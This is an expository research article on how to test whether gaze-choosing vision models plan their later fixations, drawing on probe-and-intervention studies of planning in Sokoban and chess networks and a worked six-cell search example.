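# Testing whether vision models plan their future fixations: probes and causal interventions on glimpse and token-selection policies

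## Which models choose where to look, and what would it mean for them to plan?

Most computer vision models process a whole image at once. A smaller group works more like an eye. These models sample one small region in detail, store information about it, move to another region, and answer after a handful of such looks. The location of each look is called a fixation, the image data it yields is a glimpse, and the ordered sequence of fixations on one image is a scanpath. When such a model picks its next fixation, has it already chosen the one after that?

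Scanpaths alone cannot show whether a model plans, because a model that works out three fixations in advance and one that decides each fixation afresh could trace the same path on the same image. To tell them apart, a researcher has to search the network's activations (the numbers its units compute as it runs) for signs of a later fixation, then alter those activations to see whether the later fixation moves. Researchers have found plans this way inside networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

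### The loop of a recurrent attention model

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, set out the design that most gaze-choosing models still follow. Theirs is a recurrent neural network, which repeats the same computation many times and carries a vector of activations from one repetition to the next. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A sensor cuts several square patches out of the image, all centred on the current fixation and each twice as wide as the one before, then resizes them to the same small number of pixels. The centre comes out sharp and the surroundings blurred. This is the glimpse.
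2. An encoder turns the patches into a feature vector $g_t$. It also takes in the coordinates of the fixation, since a patch on its own carries no record of where it came from.
3. The network updates its memory state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, g_t)$. In the classification experiments $h_t$ is a list of 256 numbers, and it is all that the model keeps from its earlier glimpses.
4. The glimpse policy, here a single linear layer, reads $h_t$ and outputs a pair of coordinates. The model then draws its next fixation at random from a Gaussian (a bell curve in two dimensions) centred on those coordinates, with a fixed spread.
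5. A task output reads the same $h_t$ and produces the answer, for instance which digit the image shows. In the classification experiments it does so only after the last glimpse.

Step 4 makes training awkward. Ordinary training traces an error backwards through every computation that led to it, and it cannot trace an error through a random choice of where to cut. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the policy by policy gradient, using a version called REINFORCE. The model runs many times with its random choices, and each run earns a reward. Training then shifts the parameters so that fixations from runs that did better than expected become more probable, and fixations from runs that did worse become less so. Writing $\ell_{t+1}$ for the fixation drawn from $h_t$, the update for the fixations over $M$ runs is

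$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\ell^{\,i}_{t+1}\mid h^{\,i}_t)\,\bigl(R^{\,i}-b^{\,i}_t\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R^{\,i}$ the reward of run $i$, and $b^{\,i}_t$ a learned estimate of the reward to expect.

In the classification experiments, the model received a reward only after the last glimpse, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every fixation in a run therefore shares the credit for the final answer, including one that revealed little itself but led to a useful one later. This makes it possible for the model to learn to plan, but doesn't guarantee it.

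On 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the model's error rate fell from 42.85% with a single random glimpse to 1.29% with six glimpses, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. On 100-by-100-pixel images cluttered with fragments of other digits, its error rate with eight glimpses was 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network that processed the whole image. These gains show that the model's memory combines glimpses, but they don't show whether the model plans, because a model that chose each location only for the next patch could improve in the same way.

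*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 models published since 2014 and describes modern ones as still built from the same five components. By its count, 16 of the 24 have a trainable fixation policy. The other eight take the next location from a by-product of the main task, such as an attention map or a measure of uncertainty, so no training signal rewards their choice of location. The paper's own system replaces the Gaussian with a 64-by-64 grid of probabilities and credits each fixation only with the immediate drop in error it brings. This training signal is myopic, unlike the end-of-run reward used in 2014.

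Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Emergence of Fixational and Saccadic Movements in a Multi-Level Recurrent Attention Model*, kept REINFORCE but split the memory into two recurrent layers. The lower layer receives the glimpses and picks the fixations, while the upper layer takes input from the lower one and classifies the image.

### Agents that act, and transformers that drop tokens

Some models that choose where to look also choose actions that affect their environment. Mnih and colleagues built an early one to play Catch, a game in which a one-pixel ball falls down a 24-by-24 screen and the agent slides a paddle to meet it. At each step the network chose a fixation and a move (left, right or stay), and it was rewarded only at the end, for catching the ball. The best agent caught it about 85% of the time and learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen without being explicitly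 trained to. In robotics, *ActGaze* (2026) measures how a robot policy's actions change when parts of the camera image change, and uses the result to teach the policy where to look. In agents like these, a future look may simply follow from a future movement, which makes it harder to tell whether the gaze itself was planned.

Vision transformers are the remaining family. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. Some versions learn to keep only a subset of tokens for further processing, which is called token selection. These models have no moving gaze, and their closest equivalent to successive looks is successive layers, so it is unclear at the outset whether "planning" applies to them. But the boundary with gaze models is not sharp. *A Saccade-inspired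 Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) uses a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, to decide where a sequence of looks should go.

### Predictable, represented, used

Lag is the number of fixations ahead that a prediction refers to. Counting from the memory state $h_t$, lag 1 is the next fixation $\ell_{t+1}$ and lag 2 is $\ell_{t+2}$. Predicting lag 1 provides very little evidence of planning, because in the 2014 model the centre of the next fixation is a linear function of $h_t$ by construction, so a linear probe will recover it. The model outputs nothing about lag 2 at time $t$. A planned fixation is therefore a location at lag 2 or more that the network represents at time $t$ and that influences what the model does before or when it gets there.

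To read a network's activations, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to recover a chosen quantity from them. For gaze, the simplest version would be one probe per lag, $\hat{\ell}_{t+k} = A_k h_t + c_k$, fitted to the model's later fixations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does the equivalent with language models, training a separate probe for each distance ahead in the text. It calls its target "planning-compatible" representations, and compatibility with planning is about as much as a probe can show.

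An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see how its behaviour changes. In activation patching, a common kind of intervention described in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some targeted way, saves the activations, and then repeats one run with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried something the behaviour depends on. A probe can also supply the direction of the edit. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) proposes using probes to update an agent's internal representations so that its decisions change.

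With these tools in hand, three claims about a later fixation come apart.

In the weakest sense, a fixation is planned if it is predictable. Gaze can often be predicted without looking inside the system that produces it. DeepGaze III, a model of human eye movements, takes an image and the fixations so far and gives a probability for each possible next location, without using brain data. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) uses it to generate scanpaths. Artificial gaze is also partly predictable. Hassler and colleagues found that their model's second to fourth fixations cluster in different parts of the image depending on the task and dataset, so a forecaster who knew only the dataset would predict them better than chance.

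A stronger claim is that the memory state $h_t$ represents the later fixation, meaning that a simple probe can read the fixation from $h_t$. The image and the fixations so far determine $h_t$, so a powerful enough predictor given those inputs could match any probe on $h_t$. Evidence for the claim would therefore be the same simple probe doing clearly better on $h_t$ than on the raw inputs. No probe could predict $\ell_{t+2}$ perfectly, because it depends partly on where the random draw puts $\ell_{t+1}$ and on what the glimpse there contains.

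Even if a probe predicts a model's future fixations well, the model may not be planning them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models writing stories, points out that a network may contain information about the future because it is useful for the current prediction. The same could easily happen with gaze. If a model's memory records "something curved at upper left" because this helps to classify the digit, that record would also let a probe forecast a later look at the upper left.

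To show that a model plans its fixations, we need evidence that it uses its representation of them, so that changing the representation changes where the model looks to match. Finding the information in the model is not enough. In the two-layer network of Pan and colleagues, the upper layer reads the lower one, so it may well contain information about coming fixations that a probe might find. But after training, the lower layer alone picks the fixations, and it receives nothing from the upper layer. It follows from the equations, without an experiment, that editing the upper layer cannot change where the model looks.

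A model's architecture usually doesn't settle whether it plans, so researchers have to edit its internal representations and see what changes. Language-model researchers have started to require this kind of test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a feature as a plan only if it has a causal effect on the planned word, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* notes that stronger accounts also require an effect on the text leading up to that word. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that most probes had little causal effect.

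An edit can fail even when the model uses the information being edited. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes on a network that tracks probabilities over the hidden states of a simple random process. An ordinary least-squares probe read those probabilities almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along its directions had almost no effect. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights were far less accurate, with more than ten times the loss, but edits made with them mostly had the expected effect. The network was using the information, but the most accurate probe gave the wrong directions for changing it. Someone who tried only a least-squares probe on a gaze model and saw no change in the scanpath could wrongly conclude that the model had no plan.

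### Why it matters, and what researchers have tried

A network can learn to plan without being designed to. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error and had no planning component, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a consensus in the literature that this kind of network plans. Mnih and colleagues proposed their attention model as, among other things, a "perceptual module" for robots and game-playing agents. Anyone checking such a system for plans would naturally start with the part that chooses actions. If the gaze policy had learned to plan its looks several steps ahead, it would already be deciding some of what evidence reaches the rest of the system, and a check of only the action-choosing part would miss this. This is a reason to run the test, not a finding about any existing system.

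Four arXiv searches on gaze policies in December 2026 found no study that trained probes to predict later fixations and then edited the representation the probes found. The searches did not cover token-selection policies, so we can only presume that the same gap exists for them.

Some work comes close to testing whether models plan where to look. *GazeVLM* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images and emits gaze actions, each naming a region to attend to. It intervenes on those actions and concludes that the model relies on them to answer correctly, but the interventions change the current look rather than a future one, and they act on the model's output rather than a hidden state. In robotics, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that probes of models that turn images and instructions into movements have focused on static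 quantities rather than future ones.

The closest study, *Emergent brain-like representations in a goal-directed neural network model of visual search*, reports "prospective fixation signals" in the internal representations of a network that learned to find a target object in natural scenes. The abstract gives no lag for these signals and mentions no intervention, so the result counts as "represented" on the scale above.

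Such signals may not reflect planning. In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Goal-driven Model of Visual Search in Natural Scenes Replicates Human Behavior*, Pourrahimi, Rish and Bashivan (2025) trained a search model's memory to locate the target from random sequences of fixations, then froze the memory and trained a policy to choose fixations. Any information in that memory about later fixations therefore did not come from learning to choose them. Their linear decoders found a map of how closely each part of the scene resembles the target. Pourrahimi (2025), in *Human-like behavior and neural representations emerge in a neural network*, adds that priority maps in the group's model persist over time and change with each eye movement. If such a map has two high peaks, the model will probably fixate both, and a probe could predict the second location well before the gaze arrives, even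 if the network had not yet selected it as the second fixation.

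## How was planning found inside Sokoban and chess networks?

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares inside a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. A player who picks each step only for its immediate benefit often gets stuck, which makes the game a common test of planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a Sokoban network that had no simulator of the game and no search procedure. Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solve more levels when made to stand still for a few steps before moving. This looks like thinking ahead, but behaviour alone could not rule out well-tuned rules of thumb.

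Their working definition is that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They test each part of this definition in turn. They probe the network for pieces of a plan, watch the plan form and change, then edit it to see whether the agent's behaviour follows the edited plan.

Their version of Sokoban has an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). An encoder turns the board into a grid of the same size with 32 numbers per square, and three recurrent layers process this grid. The stack of layers runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has a cell state, which also holds 32 numbers per square and carries information from one tick to the next. After training on 250 million moves, the agent solved 97.3%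 of unseen levels of the kind it had trained on.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store facts about individual squares, and they chose two to probe for. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which it will next push a box off a square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

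Their main probe looks at one square at a time. It takes the 32 numbers $g_{x,y}$ that the cell state holds for the square (here $g$ stands for the cell state, not for the features of a glimpse) and computes a score for each value $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y}$$

The probe predicts the value with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, in five vectors of 32 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route by itself.

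The researchers scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions of agent movement, and probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for box pushes. The same probe trained on the raw observation of the square scored zero for three of the directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth.

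That baseline is weak because a single square's contents give almost no information about where the agent will go. In a fairer comparison, where both probes get a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline reaches about 0.33 to 0.35 for agent movement and 0.40 to 0.42 for box pushes. The probe on the last layer's cell state reaches about 0.87 for agent movement and 0.92 to 0.93 for box pushes. Widening the patch helps the baseline far more than it helps the cell-state probe, so the network seems to store information about a square at that square's own position.

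Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of coming actions, such as "left in two steps, up in three". They trained probes with 10,240 parameters each on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These beat the raw-observation baseline by only a small margin. The agent's plan specifies what will happen at a square, but not directly when. A researcher who tried only probes like these, the obvious first choice for a gaze model, would have found little in this network and might have concluded that it did not plan.

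### Watching the plan form

Decoding every square at once gives a map of the board with arrows that mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded this map at each tick and found that several routes grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They compare this to bidirectional search.

Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the early plan pushed a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from squares it needed to reach. Over the following ticks, the plan shifted to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall mid-episode, the plan rerouted around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only sometimes.

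These are chosen examples in handmade levels, and calling the change "evaluation" is an interpretation. The measurements behind it are stronger evidence. The researchers made the agent stand still for five "thinking steps" at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three thinking steps to do so at length 14. A search working backwards from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern, since it has further to go in a longer corridor.

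Over the first 50 million moves of training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps at about the same stage as the probes began to score well. This correlation is also consistent with planning, but the benefit and the probe scores could both simply improve as the agent gets better at the game, so the argument depends on the edits.

### Writing a different plan into the network

The vectors that read the plan can also change it. To make the network represent value $k$ at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector to the cell state there:

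$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$, the squared length of the vector. If the network uses the same directions as the probe, the agent should behave as though $k$ were part of its plan.

The researchers tested this on levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short one without intervention. In one set of levels, the routes were the agent's own paths to the area with the boxes, and in the other they were a box's paths to its target. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight rotated and reflected versions. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the direction leading into the long route's first square to that square, until the agent had made that move.

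An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an edit that just broke the network would fail. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
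| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors diverted the agent from its own short route about 30% of the time, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points across random probes. Without this baseline, a 30% success rate might have looked like evidence of a plan. The trained vectors did far better than random ones at every layer for the agent's route. For the box's route, they did better by only 25 percentage points at layer 1, and the result was clearest at layer 3.

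Both parts of the edit contributed. Without the "never" vectors on the short route, success fell, and it fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Scaling the vectors too far up or down also lowered success. A weak edit leaves the plan unchanged, and a very strong one probably pushes the activations outside the range the network can handle.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, which is more impressive than making it take a worse route. They used 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without thinking time. Adding a direction vector at the corridor entrance, or at the box beside it, enabled the agent to solve such levels, much as thinking time does. The effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, editing the agent's planned path worked well, but editing the box's planned path did no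 better than a random vector, so testing only the box edit at that layer would have missed the effect.

The researchers also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a Sokoban network without recurrence, and preliminary probing results from a simplified Pac-Man game.

### A harder test of the same idea

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* criticises the handmade levels as too easy and the edit as too blunt. Simple addition raises the chosen score by the same amount whatever it was before, and may leave a competing direction with a high score too. This study's edit instead makes the smallest change to the activations $h$ that brings the chosen score up to a set level $\alpha$:

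$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If the score $p\cdot h$ is below $\alpha$, the edit raises it to $\alpha$; otherwise the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero. They ran the test on about 24,000 situations from a standard set of hard levels, with a separately trained DRC.

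The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Edits made with it changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many edits failed because they would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, and the agent tended not to make those pushes. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The agent-movement probe predicted fairly well, with an F1 of 72.3%, but its edits worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any of the three directions counted.

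The low figure for agent movement contrasts with the success rates above 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. Those levels offered two workable routes, whereas an edit in a hard level often pushes the network toward a move that makes no sense there. The number of squares edited may also matter. This study edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the plan remained and contradicted the edit. In most cases, once the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan, the network formed a better one and followed it.

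### From probes to the mechanism

Probes do not explain how the network computes its plan, so *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by largely the same team, examines the network's parts instead. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is the map formed by one of those numbers across the whole board. The team inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand.

Fifty-nine of the 96 channels are "path channels". Most of these are easy to interpret. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Twenty path channels cover box movement, 10 cover agent movement, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-term information, such as the next action or target positions, or have no clear meaning.

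To check this sorting, the team erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from its observation. This removes stored plans and leaves quick reactions mostly intact. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more path channels, so the team also erased random sets of 37 of them. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

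The network extends the plan through its convolution kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square's value depends on the values around it.

1. At the start, the encoder switches on path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. "Plan extension kernels" then lengthen these fragments. If "box right" is active at one square, the forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right. A backward kernel does the reverse from the target. Other kernels carry activation into a channel for a different direction, which produces a turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
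3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it step by step, and another route can then take over.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each channel suppresses the others until the strongest is left. When the team cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel stores the later direction until the earlier box has passed. Suppression occurs only among the short-term channels, so it does not erase the later plan.

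Understanding the mechanism also made the edits more effective. The team changed path channels directly in 10,000 situations, again counting a success if any alternative action could be forced. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly better than the probe's 82.5%. Edits to the agent channels worked in 53.2%, compared with the probe's 20.7%. The agent score is still low because those channels matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team included situations in which it was. Edits to the channels that pass the next action to the output worked in 99.7% of cases, but this result is the least informative about planning because those channels hold a decision already made, much like the next fixation in a gaze model.

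According to the team, the probes are weaker because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the path channels, as well as on the path channels themselves. If so, this is the same gap between predicting and editing that appeared in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Most of the analysis covers one trained network, but the main findings hold in four others trained from different random starting points.

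Researchers disagree about whether the network is searching. Bush and colleagues think it is. The 2024 study found no representation of a plan's value and no sign that the network compares several complete plans, and its researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in that sense. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism that picks between them, and its researchers suggest that path-channel activations work somewhat like estimates of value. All three studies found that the network stores its future moves and acts on them, and a test on a gaze model would need to reproduce this finding.

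### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It takes in one position and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

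The chess study used puzzles with one winning line. In its example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move overall but White's second, so it corresponds to lag 2 in a scanpath. The study tested whether the network represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

They started with about 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. For each position, they then looked for a small change, such as an added or missing piece, that altered the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Responding to such a change is more likely to depend on looking ahead than on recognizing a simple pattern. They could then patch activations from the altered position into the original, one square and layer at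 a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, which excluded the changed square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55. In later layers, patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect, as one would expect from a network about to output that move.

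Information about the third move therefore has to get from that move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Attention heads move information between squares, each using its own table of attention weights. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often has a large weight for this connection. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

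Other heads connect squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In each puzzle, the researchers blocked the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from passing information out of that piece's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after landing.

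The probe in this study copies the form of an attention weight. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as a candidate for the third move's landing square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation vector at square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

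The evidence for look-ahead in the chess network is strong but covers a narrow set of positions. The filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues inserted a different route and the agent's moves changed to suit it. Jenner and colleagues instead removed information about the third move, which made the network worse at choosing the first. This shows that the network depends on that information, but they did not test whether inserting a different third move would change the first move to suit it.

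### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tools to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The network's look-ahead seems to approach its limit at the seventh move, where patching had small effects and a probe was only slightly more accurate than one on a random network.

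The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle, and an average over all positions would have blurred the differences. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Look-ahead effects were strongest when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere. They were weakest when the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's last move. The same ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several distances. Head L12H12 also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not.

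Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares alternative lines of play. Only about 600 of four million puzzles were suitable, because the test required two promising first moves, each with substantial probability from the network and a clear continuation. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as expected if a later move counts in favour of its own line. The effects were small, and the groups plotted contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

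### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

In all of this work, a successful edit changes what the network does, but a plan can also exist without controlling the final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", almost half of which end in checkmate.

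The look-ahead in these puzzles was largely intact. Probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. Zeroing the same single weight in L12H12 still reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

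The researchers trace the failure to a learned preference for safe play. The forgotten solutions usually involve a sacrifice, and the network mostly replaces them with quiet moves. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers edited the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference is useful in some positions. When the researchers ran the search that generates the network's training targets, the targets put an average of 93.1% of their weight on the winning move, so the network was not simply reproducing what it was trained on.

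A gaze model could fail in the same way if it represented a useful later fixation but then looked at the image centre by default. An experimenter who recorded only where the model looked would conclude that it had no plan, or that an edit had failed. Sandmann and colleagues could detect the look-ahead because they measured changes in the probability of a move that the network did not play. A gaze experiment would need a similarly graded measure, such as the change in the probability of a fixation.

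### What made these networks tractable

The games made planning easier to find in all of these studies. Both networks receive the whole board at the start, so all the information needed for a complete plan is available before the first move. A gaze model instead gathers information through successive glimpses, and each one may justify changing the plan.

The rules are also deterministic, so a push or a chess move always has the same result. Bush and colleagues' trained agent always took its highest-scoring action. It could therefore carry out a plan formed at the start many steps later, and its later behaviour made good labels for the probes. In the 2014 gaze model, by contrast, a random draw shifts every fixation.

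Moves are also discrete. A probe learns one vector for each of a square's five possible values, and the researcher can choose which vector to add. Fixations in a continuous image have no such fixed set of values.

In both networks, parts of the hidden state correspond to individual squares of the board. A probe could therefore read one square of the Sokoban network from 32 numbers, and a single attention weight in the chess network could link the landing squares of two moves. The failed probes for timed actions suggest that the Sokoban plan would have been much harder to find without this alignment. The 2014 gaze model lacks it, because no part of its 256-number memory is built to represent a particular region of the image, such as the upper left.

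Finally, the researchers knew the solutions. Each chess puzzle came with its winning line, and each handmade Sokoban level had exactly two sensible routes, so they knew in advance which squares to edit and what should happen next. By contrast, nobody knows the best order of fixations for most images.

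## When does a model gain anything by planning its fixations?

Training pushes a network toward planning only if planning earns more reward than choosing the best next fixation each time. On some tasks both strategies pick the same fixations, so training on those tasks would not favor planning. Before probing a model, a researcher should therefore ask how much more reward planning earns on the model's task, and whether the training method passes that extra reward on to the network.

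### Two policies and six cells

Let $r_{t+1}$ be the reward that fixation $\ell_{t+1}$ brings, for instance the rise in the probability of a correct answer. A myopic policy picks each fixation for this reward alone:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t+1}\mid h_t,\ell\bigr]$$

A planning policy also counts what the fixation makes possible afterwards:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t+1}+\gamma V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,\ell\bigr]$$

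Here $V(h_{t+1})$ is the most reward the model can expect from its remaining glimpses, and it is zero after the last one. The discount $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. It ranges from 0, where the second formula reduces to the first, to 1, where a later reward counts as much as an immediate one. Both formulas assume that the memory state keeps everything relevant from the glimpses so far.

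A small example shows how the policies can differ. A target hides in one of six cells in a row, with these probabilities:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A look centred on cell 2, 3, 4 or 5 reveals that cell and both its neighbours, and the model earns a reward of 1 when it finds the target. A look at cell 3 finds the target with probability 0.15 + 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.57. The next table gives this probability for every first look and the most that a second look can add.

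| First look | Cells revealed | Found after one look | Best second look | Found after two looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.52 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.57 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.48 | 2 | 1.00 |

With a single look, the best centre is 3. A myopic policy with two looks also starts at 3, because it ignores the second look when choosing the first. If the first look misses the target, cells 1, 5 and 6 remain, and no single look covers all three. The policy then looks at 5, which adds 0.28 for a total of 0.85. This total makes its first look the worst of the four.

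The planning policy starts at 2. This lowers the chance of finding the target on the first look by 0.05, but the remaining cells are next to each other, so a second look at 5 covers them all. Looking at 5 and then 2 is just as likely to find the target but takes slightly longer on average, so any discount factor below 1 favours starting at 2.

Planning can help even when later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, looking at 3 and then 5 is worth $0.57+0.28\gamma$, and looking at 2 and then 5 is worth $0.52+0.48\gamma$. The second sequence is worth more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.25, though the threshold would differ for other tasks.

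In both policies, the second look is at 5, so a probe that predicted "5" before the first look could succeed on either kind of model. The policies differ only in where they look first.

Even a model that starts at 2 may not contain a plan. If it was trained only on this list of probabilities, it could have learned to always start there. Varying the probabilities from image to image would rule that out, but the network could still learn to estimate $V$, a single number for how good each first look is, without representing where the second look would go. A correct first look therefore justifies searching the network for a plan, but doesn't show that there is one.

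### People adjust their first look to the number of looks they have

Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, ran a similar test on 16 people. Participants searched irregular shapes for a hidden target that appeared only when they looked within 6.5 degrees of visual angle of it. As with the six cells, the chance of success depended on how much of the shape their fixations covered. Participants saw the outline for 750 ms before they could start searching. In some blocks of trials they then had 250 ms to search, enough for one eye movement, and in others about 550 ms, enough for two. They knew which kind of block they were in.

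A myopic searcher makes the same first fixation at both search times, while a planning searcher may not. The researchers generated random shapes, ran a model of each searcher on them, and kept four. The planning model's first fixation depended on the search time for two of these shapes but not for the other two.

People's first fixations shifted between the short and long conditions for the two shapes where the planning model predicted a shift. These shifts were in the predicted direction but slightly smaller than predicted. First fixations did not shift significantly for the other two shapes.

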